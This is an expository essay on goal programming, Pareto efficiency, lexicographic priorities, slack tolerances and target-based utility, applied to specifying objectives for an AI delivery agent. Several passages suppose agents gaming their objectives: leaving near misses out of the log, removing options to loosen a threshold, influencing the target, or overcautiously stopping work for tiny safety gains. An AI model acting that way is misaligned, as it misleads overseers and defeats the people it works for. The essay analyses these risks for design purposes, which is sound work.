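Weighted goal programming can choose a plan even when another is better on one goal and no worse on the rest. Setting every target at the best value any plan can reach prevents this. Ogryczak points out that the same fix fails for the Chebyshev variant, because two plans can have the same worst miss while one does better on other goals. Typical software picks among tied solutions more or less at random, so it may return the worse plan.

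Ogryczak traces the problem to a conflict between two assumptions. In classical goal programming, no outcome is preferable to hitting every target, but under Pareto efficiency, a gain on one attribute is always preferable if nothing else gets worse. Both assumptions can hold only when no available outcome improves on the targets.

Researchers soon found ways to detect and remove inefficiency. González-Pachón and Romero credit Hannan with a test, published in 1980, for whether a solution is efficient. Such a test usually holds every attribute at its present level or better and looks for any remaining improvement. Starting from plan A, the search finds plan E. Masud and Hwang showed in 1981 that one extra step guarantees an efficient solution. After minimizing the unwanted deviations, the programme maximizes the sum of the wanted ones, such as parcels above their target or near misses below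 theirs.

That extra step brings back the question of scale. Suppose the depot had a sixth plan with 103 deliveries, 2 near misses and 60 units of energy. It would tie with A and E on unwanted deviations. Its wanted deviations would total 3 in raw units against E's 1, so it would win, but in percentages they would total 3% against E's 50%, so E would win. Both plans are efficient, so the efficiency requirement does not determine which of them the operator should have.

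Tamiz and Jones's procedure, in *Goal programming and pareto efficiency* (1996), works goal by goal, identifying which goals can still be improved and using information about the user's preferences to decide how to improve them. It also detects "Pareto unboundedness", where an attribute can improve without limit without worsening the others. Such a model has no efficient solution to restore, and its builder has usually forgotten a constraint. Later work extended these methods to non-linear problems and problems with whole-number variables. González-Pachón and Romero conclude that the critics had made "a mountain out of a molehill", which seems right as a judgment about computation.

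### Pushing past the target

In 1980, Andrzej Wierzbicki and colleagues at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis began developing the reference point method for analysing environmental models. The user still names a level for each attribute, but the computer treats these levels differently. *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support* (Wierzbicki, 1998) distinguishes three cases. If the levels are out of reach, the computer gets as close as it can. If they are just attainable, it delivers them. If they can all be exceeded, it looks for an outcome that is better on every attribute.

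Wierzbicki compares the computer to a perfect staff working for a boss who sets target levels. If the targets turn out to be easy, the perfect staff keeps working and returns with a better result than the boss requested, whereas a staff that satisfices in Simon's sense stops once it has met them.

The mathematics needs only a small change. For an "at most" goal, the ordinary penalty ignores the shortfall n, whereas the reference point version subtracts it:

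sᵢ = (vᵢpᵢ − uᵢnᵢ) / kᵢ

A scalarizing function then combines the scores into a single ranking. Ogryczak and Lahoda's version minimizes the largest sᵢ and then, among tied solutions, minimizes the sum of the sᵢ. With all weights and scales equal to 1, the point (1, 3) in their example scores 1 and 0, while (1, 2) scores 1 and −1. Both largest scores are 1, but the sums are 1 and 0, so (1, 2) ranks higher. The second step is essential because the first alone would accept even (1, 4).

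This always gives an efficient solution. If another solution were better on one attribute and worse on none, its scores would have a lower sum, so the programme would have selected it instead.

The negative weight on n breaks the convention that all weights in a goal programme are zero or positive. In *A Goal Programming Model of the Reference Point Method*, Ogryczak (1992) admits that this is a crucial change in philosophy, but dismisses as "scholastic" the question of whether the result is still goal programming.

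In this version, beating one target by a wide margin can make up for missing another, which matters for safety. Ogryczak (1997), in *Preemptive Reference Point Method*, gives an example with three attributes to minimize. One outcome misses the first target by 1 and meets the other two exactly. Another misses the first and second by 1 each but beats the third by 10. If missing and beating targets carry equal weight, the method ranks the second outcome higher. Ogryczak proposes minimizing all the misses before giving any credit for beating targets.

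An advertising example in the same paper shows how far the push can go. A firm wants to spend no more than $100,000, reach at least 750,000 exposures and spend no more than $70,000 on television. Each $1,000 buys 10,000 exposures on television or 7,500 on radio. The firm can meet all three targets for about $76,700, with $70,000 on television and the rest on radio. But the model also has lower-priority aims, the first of which is to maximize exposures, so its solution is to spend the full $100,000, including $70,000 on television, for 925,000 exposures. If saving money had come first among the lower aims, the solution would have been the $76,700 plan, which is also efficient.

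For an advertising budget, this may be exactly what management wants. For an AI objective, it has a drawback that none of these works discusses, so the argument here is inferred from their formulas. Under a plain goal programme, an agent has no reason to sacrifice anything unmeasured to deliver a 101st parcel. A negative weight restores that reason for the 101st parcel and every one after it. Suppose two plans have the same near misses and energy use, but one delivers 100 parcels and the other delivers 130 by leaving them out in the rain. If nobody measures wet parcels, the second plan dominates the first, and any method that guarantees efficiency must reject the first.

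Efficiency therefore conflicts with stopping at "enough". A safety-minded designer may want to keep part of what operations researchers repaired as a defect. Making the negative weight very small helps little. When no other measured attribute stands in the way, even a tiny bonus pushes the optimizer to the limit, as the lower-priority aim did with the advertising budget.

Plan A's extra near miss is still hard to defend. A designer could reward reductions in near misses beyond the target but not extra deliveries, so that the agent prefers E to A but gains nothing from a 101st parcel. This would work only while the near-miss count stays accurate, because an agent that gains from every near miss it removes also gains from leaving near misses out of the log. Indifference doesn't make a plain goal programme safe either, since the agent still has to choose somehow between plans that score equally.

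### Good designs that fall apart

James Ignizio, the engineer who had planned the Apollo antennas, came to distrust optimal solutions because they could be fragile. In the late 1960s he had to site the launchers and radars of the air-defence system now known as Patriot. An exact search found deployments that were optimal or nearly so on paper, but slight changes in some combination of positions, weather and the targets' signatures often caused a dramatic drop in performance. Deployments found by a rule of thumb performed almost as well on paper and were quite stable. Similarly, a small fall in temperature together with a small rise in pressure could ruin the beam of a torpedo's acoustic array, even if the array was optimal by calculation.

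In the 1999 article *System Stability*, Ignizio tried to measure how quickly a design degrades. A genetic algorithm normally starts with poor solutions and improves them by recombining and mutating the better ones. Ignizio ran the process in reverse, starting from a finished design and counting the generations until it was only minimally acceptable. For a telecommunications network with a minimum acceptable score of 60, the optimal design fell from 100 to 60 in 10 generations, while a design that started at 94 lasted more than 20.

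In a comparison of ten air-defence deployments, the most stable by far was not Pareto efficient. It cost 53 units and had an effectiveness of 81.62, while another deployment cost 52 and had an effectiveness of 84.42. The deployment with the best ratio of effectiveness to cost was very unstable under slight changes.

Ignizio tested only nine problems and says that they cannot prove the hypothesis. The sturdier designs also came from genetic algorithms, so the results may reflect how those algorithms search rather than a general advantage of suboptimal designs. Efficiency can also be defended by adding stability to the list of attributes, since the sturdy deployment is then no longer dominated. Ignizio's *Illusions of optimality* (1999) recommends essentially this and proposes a way to include stability in the design process. But this defence works only for people who already know what their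 list lacks. In the air-defence case, anyone who had discarded dominated options at the start would have lost the best candidate before finding out that stability mattered.

González-Pachón and Romero generally hold that every solution should be efficient, but they accept that in fields such as engineering design it can be sensible to disregard efficiency and concentrate on stability.

### Scales and weights that nobody quite chose

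Three ways of scaling the same deviations selected three different plans for the depot. Some scaling methods also make the choice depend on options that nobody would take. Dividing each deviation by the largest one for that goal among the available plans selected D, with a total of 0.8 against 1 for each of the others. Adding a plan that delivers 50 parcels with 2 near misses and 50 units of energy should not matter, because plan B delivers 90 with the same near misses and energy. But the added plan raises the largest shortfall in deliveries from 10 to 50, so each missing parcel counts one fifth as much. B's total drops from 1 to 0.2 and D's from 0.8 to 0.48, so the programme switches from D to B.

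A planner with a fixed list of options might never notice this problem. An AI agent that generates its own options would be more exposed to it, because its choice among the good plans would depend on which bad plans it had happened to consider.

Dividing by the target causes a different problem when someone revises the target. If the depot's operator cuts the energy target from 50 to 25, each excess unit adds 4 percentage points instead of 2. The operator wanted to save more energy but also unintentionally doubled the weight of energy relative to parcels. A fixed scale avoids both problems. For example, the operator could declare that 10 missing parcels are as bad as 5 extra units of energy, and keep that rate even if the targets or options change.

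Someone still has to supply the rate, and Lewis (2011) observes that targets and unit penalties are often difficult or impossible to determine with any confidence, so managers may have to specify them subjectively. One technique that helps is the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which the user compares goals two at a time, judging how many times more important one is than the other, and a calculation turns the answers into weights. Lara and Romero instead used an interactive procedure to obtain weights for a model of dairy-cow rations in Andalusia. González-Pachón and Romero recommend varying the weights to see whether the solution changes.

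Pairwise comparison makes judgments more orderly, but it can leave their meaning unclear. "Safety is five times as important as energy" does not define a trade-off until someone specifies how much safety and how much energy. Applying that ratio to percentage deviations gives one exchange rate between near misses and units of energy, and applying it to deviations on another scale gives a different one. It is harder for the operator to say how much extra energy they would accept to avoid one near miss, but that answer has a definite meaning.

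### Setting and revising targets

A target that is too low can lead to waste, while one that is too high has the same effect as no target. If the depot's operator asks for 1,000 deliveries a day and no plan can reach that number, every plan falls short by 1,000 minus the number it delivers, so minimizing the shortfall is the same as maximizing deliveries. Romero's *Handbook of Critical Issues in Goal Programming* (1991) lists this kind of equivalence with ordinary linear programming among the signs of a poor model. The problem matters even more in an AI system, where the designer might believe that the target limits how much the agent tries to achieve.

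Some specialists nevertheless recommended unreachable targets. Milan Zeleny, who contributed *The pros and cons of goal programming* (1981) to the debate, had earlier proposed the method of the displaced ideal. It sets targets far enough outside the attainable range that getting as close as possible to them yields an efficient solution. Wierzbicki objects that this destroys goal programming's main attraction, since people can no longer name a level they would be content with. Unreachable targets would be an even greater problem for restraining an optimizer, because the agent would never reach the point where it may stop.

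People rarely know the right targets in advance, so many analysts let them revise their targets repeatedly. The user sets targets, the computer calculates a solution, and the user compares it with earlier ones and adjusts the targets. At the depot, the weighted programme first selects plan B, with 90 deliveries. An operator who finds that too few might relax the energy target from 50 to 60, and plans A and E would then meet every target. Ogryczak and Lahoda see an important advantage in not requiring the user's preferences to stay consistent, because understanding of a problem usually changes along the way.

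Later versions ask for two levels per attribute. The aspiration level is the target, and the reservation level is the worst value the user regards as acceptable. For an attribute to be kept low, with aspiration level a and reservation level r, Ogryczak and Lahoda give a measure of dissatisfaction u that depends on the outcome q:

- Below a: u = β(q − a) / (r − a), with β between 0 and 1
- Between a and r: u = (q − a) / (r − a)
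- Above r: u = 1 + γ(q − r) / (r − a), with γ greater than 1

Suppose the operator hopes for 50 units of energy and would tolerate 60, and the analyst sets β to 0.1 and γ to 10. A plan that uses 55 units scores 0.5, and one that uses 60 scores 1. At 62 units the score rises to 3, while at 40 it is only −0.1. The penalty per unit is therefore no longer constant, as it was in the basic method. Because the slope only gets steeper as energy use rises, linear programming can still handle the formula.

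The two levels also replace explicit weights. The narrower the gap between them, the more heavily an attribute counts. If the operator hopes for 2 near misses and would tolerate 3, one extra near miss affects the score as much as 10 extra units of energy. Many people will find levels easier to supply than weights, but the levels still set exchange rates between attributes, even when the operator picks them casually. A designer who uses this formula for an AI system should work out those rates before running it.

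The constant β sets the size of the bonus for doing better than the aspiration level. Any positive value keeps the guarantee of efficiency, but setting β to zero removes both the bonus and the guarantee. The formula allows a different β for each attribute, so a designer could reward further reductions in near misses and nothing else.

Users can also set targets for the achievement functions themselves, which is called meta-goal programming. The depot's operator could ask for a total miss of at most 15% and a largest miss of at most 10%, instead of choosing between the two measures. Plans B and D would both qualify, and the operator could then tighten either figure. This makes it less important to pick the right variant at the start.

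Interactive revision protects a planner who sees each proposal before it is carried out. It gives much less protection to the operator of an agent that acts on its own between revisions, because the agent may cause damage by pursuing badly chosen initial targets before anyone can correct them.

### Faults of the method or of its users

Hannan's *An assessment of some criticisms of goal programming* (1985) weighs how serious each shortcoming is and looks for the conditions under which the method is easiest to defend in theory. Romero's *Handbook* goes further in defending the method, arguing that most disappointing results come from careless formulation rather than from the logic of goal programming. Its examples include naive weights, wrongly constructed achievement functions and missing deviation variables.

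Leaving out one deviation variable is a small error, but it can turn a goal into a hard constraint. If the analyst omits the excess p from the depot's energy equation, the equation becomes f(x) + n = 50. Since n cannot be negative, no plan can now use more than 50 units. This excludes A, D and E without warning, and the operator still believes that energy is only a goal.

Jones and Tamiz (2010), in *Detection and Restoration of Pareto Inefficiency*, acknowledge that goal programming mixes satisficing with optimizing. Part of the disagreement over Pareto-inefficient solutions, where one goal could be improved without worsening any other, comes from this mixture. Such a solution is a mistake if the method is supposed to optimize, but it does what the user asked if the method is supposed to satisfice.

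Romero's defence is convincing on efficiency, because users can fix that problem with a known extra step. I find it less convincing on weights and targets, because users who must supply a dozen numbers they aren't confident about will often choose them carelessly, whether or not we call that user error.

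## What happens when priorities are strict?

A designer who ranks goals doesn't have to set exchange rates between them, which users of weighted goal programming find hard to do. If safety comes first and output second, nobody has to decide how many parcels an accident is worth. But a strict ranking is itself an extreme judgment about exchange rates. It causes most of the problems with lexicographic goal programming, because any difference at the top level, however small, outweighs everything below it.

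### Why no single score can express the order

Suppose every option has a safety level s and an output y, each anywhere between 0 and 1. The safer option always wins, and output decides only between options that are equally safe. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued utility function ranks options this way. The proof is short:

1. Suppose such a function U exists. At any safety level s, the option (s, 1) beats (s, 0), so U(s, 1) is larger than U(s, 0) and there is a gap between the two numbers.
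2. Every gap contains at least one fraction of whole numbers.
3. The gaps never overlap. If one safety level is higher than another, its worst option still beats the other's best, so its whole gap lies further up the scale.
4. Each safety level therefore needs a fraction of its own. But the fractions can be listed one after another and the numbers between 0 and 1 cannot, so there are too few fractions to go round.

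The argument depends on the top attribute being continuous. Near misses come in whole numbers, so the score −m + d/(d + 1), for m near misses and d deliveries, ranks plans by near misses first. The second term never reaches 1, so no number of deliveries can make up for even one extra near miss.

Strict priority orders violate continuity, sometimes called the Archimedean axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes continuity as one of the four axioms from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility. The first two require that the chooser can compare any two options and that the comparisons are transitive. The third, independence, requires that mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison doesn't change the preference. Continuity, the fourth, requires that if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then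 some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q.

Hausner proved in 1954 that someone who satisfies the first three axioms but not continuity still compares expected utilities, except that each option has a list of them, which the person compares from first to last. A strict order is therefore coherent, so any objection must be that it is the wrong preference for the problem. González-Pachón and Romero take this view. They blame careless use of the lexicographic variant rather than its conflict with utility functions, and recommend a variant that allows trade-offs wherever the decision-maker's preferences are clearly continuous.

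### Finite weights that give the same answer

Finding the best option is easier than ranking all of them, and ordinary weights can often do it. The simplest case has a smallest step. Let safety and output both run from 0 to 1, with safety moving in steps of 0.01, and maximize

s + 0.005y

Suppose an option's score is its safety plus 0.005 times its output, where safety is measured in steps of 0.01 and output ranges from 0 to 1. The safer option always wins, because one step of safety adds 0.01 to the score and the largest possible difference in output adds only 0.005. Any positive weight on output below 0.01 would also work. The formula fails if safety can take any value. For example, an option with safety 0.501 and output 0 scores 0.501, so it loses to a less safe option with safety 0.500 and output 1, which scores 0.505.

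Sherali and Soyster showed in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) that linear programmes always have finite weights that give the same optimum as strict priorities, even though their quantities are continuous. A linear programme has an optimum at one of the finitely many corners of its feasible region, so the gap between the best corner and the next best can replace the smallest step that discrete quantities have. This doesn't contradict Debreu, because the weighted sum may still rank other plans in the wrong order.

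A weighted sum can select the same plans as a strict order without large weights. In the depot, the strict order of near misses, deliveries and energy selected plans A and E. Weights of 1, 4 and 1 on the percentage deviations select the same two plans, with a total of 20 against 24 for D, 40 for B and 150 for C. But this depends on which plans are available. If the depot gets a new plan with 99 deliveries, 2 near misses and 50 units of energy, its total is 4, so the weighted sum selects it, while the strict order still selects A and E. The weight on deliveries would have to exceed 20 for the weighted sum to select A and E again.

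Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, give a rule that works for any linear programme with whole-number coefficients. The lowest of the objectives gets a weight of 1, the next one up gets N, the next N², and so on. The order is safe if

N ≥ 3 × Δ × C

Here C is the largest sum of absolute coefficients in any one objective, and Δ is the largest absolute determinant of any square block of the constraint matrix. Any plan that is not optimal can be improved by a move whose components are whole numbers no larger than Δ. The first objective to change under that move improves by at least 1, and each lower-priority objective worsens by at most N/3. After weighting, the losses add up to less than half the gain, so the weighted sum also improves.

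Unlike earlier weights, these do not depend on the right-hand sides of the constraints. In a goal programme the targets are on the right-hand side, so an operator could revise them without recalculating N, unless the programme also divides the deviations by the targets.

Outside linear programmes, weights that reproduce the strict order may not exist. Suppose the safety level is 1 − y², where y is output, so more output always reduces safety. The strict order selects zero output. A weighted sum maximizes 1 − y² + wy, which is largest at y = w/2 for any weight w up to 2. Every positive weight therefore produces some output and lowers safety by w²/4. A weight of 0.01 lowers safety by 0.000025, which may be acceptable, but no positive weight gives exactly the strict solution.

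According to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), positive weights exist for every "properly efficient" point on a convex frontier, meaning every efficient point where the rates of exchange stay bounded. The strict optimum in this example is not properly efficient, because the first tiny sacrifice of safety increases output at an unlimited rate.

A designer can also create this problem by choosing the wrong penalty. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated vehicle that replans ten times a second under traffic rules ranked as safety, legality and comfort. Following the ranking exactly takes four optimizations per replanning step, one for each tier and one for driving performance, whereas a weighted sum takes one. Finite weights can reproduce the strict result exactly if penalties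 are proportional to the violation, but not if penalties are squared and a rule actually constrains the vehicle. A squared penalty has zero slope at the limit, so a very small violation adds almost nothing to the total penalty. In one worked example, the vehicle is drawn towards position 10 but has a safety limit at position 3. With a squared penalty, a weight of about 77 keeps the overshoot to 0.1, but no finite weight removes it.

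The results of Hajieghrary and colleagues also count against separating priorities with weights that differ by large ratios. The conventional setting was 100 for safety, 10 for legality and 1 for comfort, all multiplied by a common scale factor. In nine of eleven kinds of driving scenario, the weights they calibrated were nearly equal across the three tiers. Where their audit could put a lower limit on the comfort weight, it was about 89, while the conventional setting gave 10 after scaling. A rule's weight has to exceed whatever the vehicle could gain by breaking that rule, and comfort rules compete with driving performance just as safety rules do.

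No set of weights stayed valid for a whole episode, and the median set lasted one sampling interval. Checking exactly whether the old weights still work requires solving the strict problem again, which removes most of the saving from reusing them.

Enormous weights are not a reliable substitute for strict priorities. Gurobi's *Working With Multiple Objective*, part of the manual for a commercial solver, warns that very large weights can cause numerical difficulties. Very small weights can push an objective's contribution below the solver's tolerances, so the solver effectively ignores it. If each of six levels has 1,000 times the weight of the next, the top weight is 10¹⁵ times the bottom one, and standard floating-point numbers carry only about 16 significant digits.

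In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Linear Programming using Grossone Methodology*, Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev avoid the need to find a suitable finite weight by using infinitesimal weights, with a special arithmetic and an adapted solution method. They also point out that finding a finite weight can take longer than solving the priority levels one by one. The level-by-level method needs at most one linear programme per objective and can stop as soon as only one solution is left.

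### Goals that never count

That early stop saves computing time, but it means that the goals further down the list had no influence on the result. Amador Hidalgo and Romero (1989), in *Redundancy in lexicographic goal programming*, looked for such redundant goals in 20 applications from the literature and found that almost 26% of the priority levels were redundant. González-Pachón and Romero, who call these goals "mere ornaments", put the number of applications at more than twenty and add that all but one had at least one redundant level and about half had two or more.

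These models were published, and their builders had presumably thought about each goal and its place in the order. The solver's output doesn't show the problem, because it includes a deviation for every goal, whether or not the goal affected the solution. A redundant goal may even reach its target by luck.

González-Pachón and Romero give three causes, all of which reduce the chance that several solutions remain tied:

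- **Too many levels.** Each level can only shrink the set of remaining solutions, so the last goals on a long list seldom have anything to choose between.
- **Targets close to the best attainable value.** Many plans may reach 100 deliveries, but perhaps only one reaches the maximum.
- **Goals that penalize deviations in both directions.** Far fewer plans deliver exactly 100 parcels than deliver at least 100.

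At the depot, lowering the near-miss target from 2 to 1 would leave only plan E after the first step, so the delivery and energy goals would no longer affect the choice. An operator who tightened the safety target might not realize it would have this effect.

The second cause is especially relevant to AI objectives because a designer may well want the system to be as safe as possible, not just safe enough. Maximizing a continuous measure of safety usually leaves only one option, so the lower goals can be specified at length without affecting what the system does. The designer can test for this by deleting each goal in turn and checking whether any decisions change over a wide range of situations. If none do, the designer can loosen the targets above that goal or merge two levels and use weights within the merged level.

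### Small changes at the top

Lower goals affect the choice only when options tie on the top goal, and a tiny change in an estimate can break such a tie. Suppose an agent divides 100 parcels each day between a fast road and a slow road. Its first goal is to minimize expected accidents and its second is to minimize delivery time. The estimated risk is one accident per million parcels on either road, so every division is equally safe and the agent sends all 100 parcels by the fast road. New data then raise the estimate for the fast road to 1.001 per million. Under strict priorities, the agent now sends all 100 parcels by the slow road, to avoid one expected accident every ten million days.

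A slight change in a coefficient can also make a weighted programme jump from one extreme plan to the other, but only when the two plans have almost the same weighted total, so the jump loses little by that measure. A lexicographic programme, by contrast, can lengthen delivery time by any amount to achieve an arbitrarily small reduction in risk.

Critics in work on fairness have pointed out the same weakness in a related rule, which treats all objectives as equally important and maximizes the lowest result, then the second lowest, and so on. They gave examples in which small perturbations made the rule's solution unstable, and *Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) later examined the rule.

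Coefficients in an AI system are often estimated from data, so exact ties are unlikely even when two options are equally safe. If an agent estimates their safety at 0.9312 and 0.9309, under a strict order it picks the first regardless of output, even though the difference may be sampling noise. Learning algorithms for ordered objectives therefore generally need some tolerance for near-ties.

### A billionth of a chance

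Uncertainty makes ties rare even when the numbers are exact. Near misses are counted in whole numbers, but the probability of a near miss can take any value between 0 and 1, so an agent that compares probabilities is again using a continuous measure at the top priority level.

Shakerinava and colleagues formalize strict priority for safety in an axiom they call Safety First. It applies to any two gambles, p and q, whose outcomes are all safe. If p is changed to include any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, q becomes the better choice, no matter how much better p was before. From this and the other axioms, they prove that the agent must compare the probabilities of safety first and may consider anything else only if those probabilities are exactly equal.

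Suppose one plan delivers 1,000 parcels with a 10 in a billion chance of a fatal accident, and another delivers none with a 9 in a billion chance. If avoiding fatal accidents has strict priority over deliveries, the second plan is selected, even if the first would deliver a million parcels or a cure for a disease. With a finite penalty that counts a fatal accident as equal to losing a billion parcels, the extra one-in-a-billion risk is equal to losing one parcel, so the first plan is selected because it delivers 1,000.

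People who say that safety comes first rarely mean that it should have strict priority. Every delivery carries some risk, so a delivery agent that followed strict priority would stop delivering if staying put were even slightly safer. It would also keep checking for as long as further checks reduced the risk. Such an agent maximizes its chance of avoiding failure, and it will sacrifice any lower-priority goal to improve that chance slightly. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the goals can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. They suggest uses such as keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely.

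One paper compares strict priority with a penalty and a constraint in a small route-planning problem. An agent has to find a short path to a destination, and its risk is the share of the path that runs through an unsafe area. When avoiding risk has strict priority, the agent goes all the way round the area. A penalty on risk lets it cut through part of the area to save distance. A constraint on risk can lead to either route, depending on how much risk the designer allows.

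Strict priority has a technical advantage over a constraint in sequential decisions. Under mild conditions, there is a fixed rule, with no randomness, that is best from every starting state, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. With a constraint on expected risk, the best rule may depend on where the agent is likely to start, and it may have to randomize. For example, if the limit is a 5% chance of failure and the two available routes have chances of 0% and 10%, an agent that wants to use the riskier but faster route as much as possible has to toss a coin to choose between them. Strict priorities violate only the continuity axiom, while constraints of this kind also violate independence.

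Moving the target from the outcome to its probability removes much of the problem. If the top goal is a failure probability of at most one in a million, then plans with failure chances of 9 and 10 in a billion both meet it, and the choice between them depends on deliveries. The designer then has to say how much risk is acceptable, which strict priority had seemed to make unnecessary.

### Slack measured from the best option

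Another remedy, offered by many solvers, is to let a higher goal get slightly worse for the sake of a lower one. The procedure in FICO's *Preemptive Goal Programming Using Objective Functions* solves the levels one by one but allows each higher objective a fixed or percentage deviation from its best value. Gurobi offers similar tolerances. This slack deals well with sampling noise and tiny differences in risk, but it can make choices inconsistent.

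Take three options, with safety listed first and output second: A (3, 1), B (2, 2) and C (1, 3). Let the slack be 1, so that the agent ignores a difference in safety of up to 1 and looks at output instead. Comparing the options in pairs gives a cycle:

- B beats A, because their safety differs by only 1 and B has more output.
- C beats B for the same reason.
- A beats C, because their safety differs by 2.

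The agent therefore has no best option. If it paid a small fee for each exchange it preferred, it could go from A to B to C and back to A, with less money than it started with.

Solvers avoid the cycle by measuring slack from the best available option instead of between pairs. With all three options available, the highest safety is 3, so the solver keeps those with a safety of at least 2. These are A and B, and it picks B because B has more output. If A is no longer available, the highest safety is 2, so C is within the slack and the solver picks C. Removing A, which the solver would not have chosen anyway, changes its choice from B to C and reduces safety from 2 to 1.

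Adding an option can have a similar effect. Suppose option D has a safety of 4 and no output. The agent doesn't choose D, but D raises the minimum safety to 3, which excludes B and leaves A as the choice. The table compares this with a fixed rule that safety must be at least 2:

| Options available | Choice with slack of 1 from the best | Choice with a fixed threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | B |
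| B, C | C | B |
| A, C | A | A |
| A, B, C, D | A | B |

This may be harmless for a planner who solves one problem with a known list of options. It is more dangerous in an agent that recalculates the best option after each step. Suppose the agent first chooses B, and its first step towards B makes A impossible. When it plans again, only B and C are left, so it switches to C and ends up with a safety of 1, which the slack ruled out at the start. Each decision followed the rule but used up the full allowance. Over a hundred decisions, an allowance that looks negligible could add up to a large loss.

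Slack also gives influence to whoever controls the list of options. A person who wanted more output could get it by withdrawing the safest option. The agent could do the same if it were able to remove options between calculations.

### Fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold avoids the cycle and doesn't depend on what else is available. With a threshold of 2, each option gets the pair (min(s, 2), y), and the agent compares the first numbers before the second. A becomes (2, 1), B stays (2, 2) and C stays (1, 3), so the order is B, A, C. Because each pair depends only on its own option, removing A can't affect how B compares with C. The order is also transitive, because lexicographic comparison of fixed lists of numbers always is. Lexicographic goal programming works this way when its top goal is "safety of at least 2".

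A weighted sum is consistent in the same way, but it could not have singled out B. If a unit of safety counts for more than a unit of output, A has the highest total, and if it counts for less, C does. If they count equally, all three tie. A designer who considers B the sensible compromise therefore needs a threshold or some other formula that isn't a plain weighted sum.

Thresholds also have weaknesses. The order is still discontinuous at the threshold, where an option with a safety of 1.999 loses to one with 2.000 regardless of their outputs. If no option reaches the threshold, the agent goes back to maximizing safety, as with any unreachable target. This happens, for example, when the limit on the probability of failure is one in a million and every action is riskier than that. Slack measured from the best option adapts to such conditions, which is presumably why solvers offer it.

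A designer can keep some of that flexibility by calculating the best attainable safety once, subtracting the slack, and using the result as a fixed threshold. In the example, the agent would set the threshold at 3 − 1 = 2 at the start and still reject C after A became unavailable. Someone would have to decide when conditions had changed enough to recalculate it, and it would be risky to leave that decision to an agent that gains output whenever the threshold falls.

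## Is aiming at a target different from maximizing expected utility?

A safety threshold separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones if the agent knows what each plan will lead to. When results are uncertain, target-based utility ranks plans by their chance of reaching the threshold. If the target itself may also be uncertain, every bounded utility function has a target that leads to the same choices as maximizing expected utility. The two aims seem different when the target is fixed, because then it only matters whether the agent gets enough, not how much it gets.

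Take a choice between a sure 50 and a coin toss that pays 0 or 100:

- With a fixed target of 40, the sure 50 always succeeds and the coin toss succeeds half the time, so the agent takes the 50.
- With a fixed target of 60, the sure 50 always fails, so the agent tosses the coin.
- If the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the sure 50 succeeds with probability 0.5. So does the coin toss, because 100 always reaches the target and 0 never does. The agent is indifferent, just like one that maximizes the expected amount.

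### Proof of the equivalence

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, proved the general result for gambles with known probabilities. Let U be a bounded utility function that never falls as the outcome x improves. (If U jumps anywhere, its value at the jump must be the upper one.)

1. Rescale U so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. This doesn't change which option has the highest expected utility.
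2. U now climbs from 0 to 1 without ever falling, so it has the form of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at most x. There is therefore a random target T with P(T ≤ x) = U(x). One way to produce it is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and let T be the lowest outcome whose utility is at least that number.
3. Make the draw independent of everything that affects the outcome X. If X turns out to be x, the probability that it meets the target is then U(x).
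4. Average over the possible outcomes:

P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x) = Σ P(X = x) × U(x) = EU(X)

The converse also holds, by the same reasoning. If we start with a random target T that is independent of the outcome and define U(x) as P(T ≤ x), then an agent that maximizes its probability of meeting the target also maximizes the expected value of U.

For example, the utility function U(x) = 1 − (1 − x/100)² gives the sure 50 a score of 0.75 and the coin toss a score of 0.5. The matching target is the lower of two independent random numbers between 0 and 100. The sure 50 misses this target only if both numbers are above 50, which happens a quarter of the time.

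### What the axioms leave open

*Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) extended the result to Leonard Savage's theory, in which probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. Savage showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent ranks options by an average of scores weighted by those beliefs. The axioms determine the scores except for the choice of a zero and a unit, but they don't determine what the scores mean. The scores can be interpreted equally well as utilities or as probabilities of meeting the target.

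An observer therefore cannot tell from an agent's choices among such options whether it is maximizing expected utility or its chance of meeting an uncertain target. LiCalzi (1999), in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty*, adds that neither procedure can be more rational than the other, since they share axioms.

Bordley and LiCalzi point out that the usual way of measuring utility already produces a probability. The analyst asks what probability p would make a gamble between the best outcome, with probability p, and the worst outcome exactly as good as getting x for sure, and then sets U(x) = p. Adding a target lets p be read as the probability of an event, namely that x meets the target.

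It is debatable whether that event is real. In *Utility-Probability Duality*, Abbas and Matheson use the same mathematics but decline to treat utilities as beliefs about a target, because they want to keep a person's beliefs separate from their preferences. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the target could be the value of walking away from the decision, a survival threshold the agent knows only imperfectly, or the prize someone in the agent's position could fairly expect, but they admit that none of these seems completely convincing. A bidder who must beat a rival's sealed offer faces a real target. But a person might prefer the sure 50 just because a second 50 would improve their life less than the first, and for that person T is only a calculating device.

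The distinction matters when an agent can investigate the target. With the uniform target, the sure 50 and the coin toss each have a 0.5 chance of success. An agent that learns T before choosing can raise its chance to 0.75 by taking the 50 when T is at most 50 and tossing the coin otherwise. An agent that maximizes the expected amount has no target to investigate. If T is a real quantity, the agent may also gain by influencing it, as a bidder would by persuading a rival to offer less. The theorem doesn't cover either strategy, because both make the outcome and the target depend on each other. A designer who ties an AI system's target to something in the world should expect the system to have reasons to use both strategies.

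### How the target distribution sets the attitude to risk

The slope of the utility function at any level equals the target's probability density at that level. Where the density is high, a small increase in the outcome makes a large difference to the chance of meeting the target.

If low targets are more likely than high ones, the slope falls as x rises and the agent is risk-averse. It will probably be satisfied with a modest amount, so it has little to gain from a large one. If high targets are more likely, the slope rises and the agent seeks risk. The table compares five targets in the original choice:

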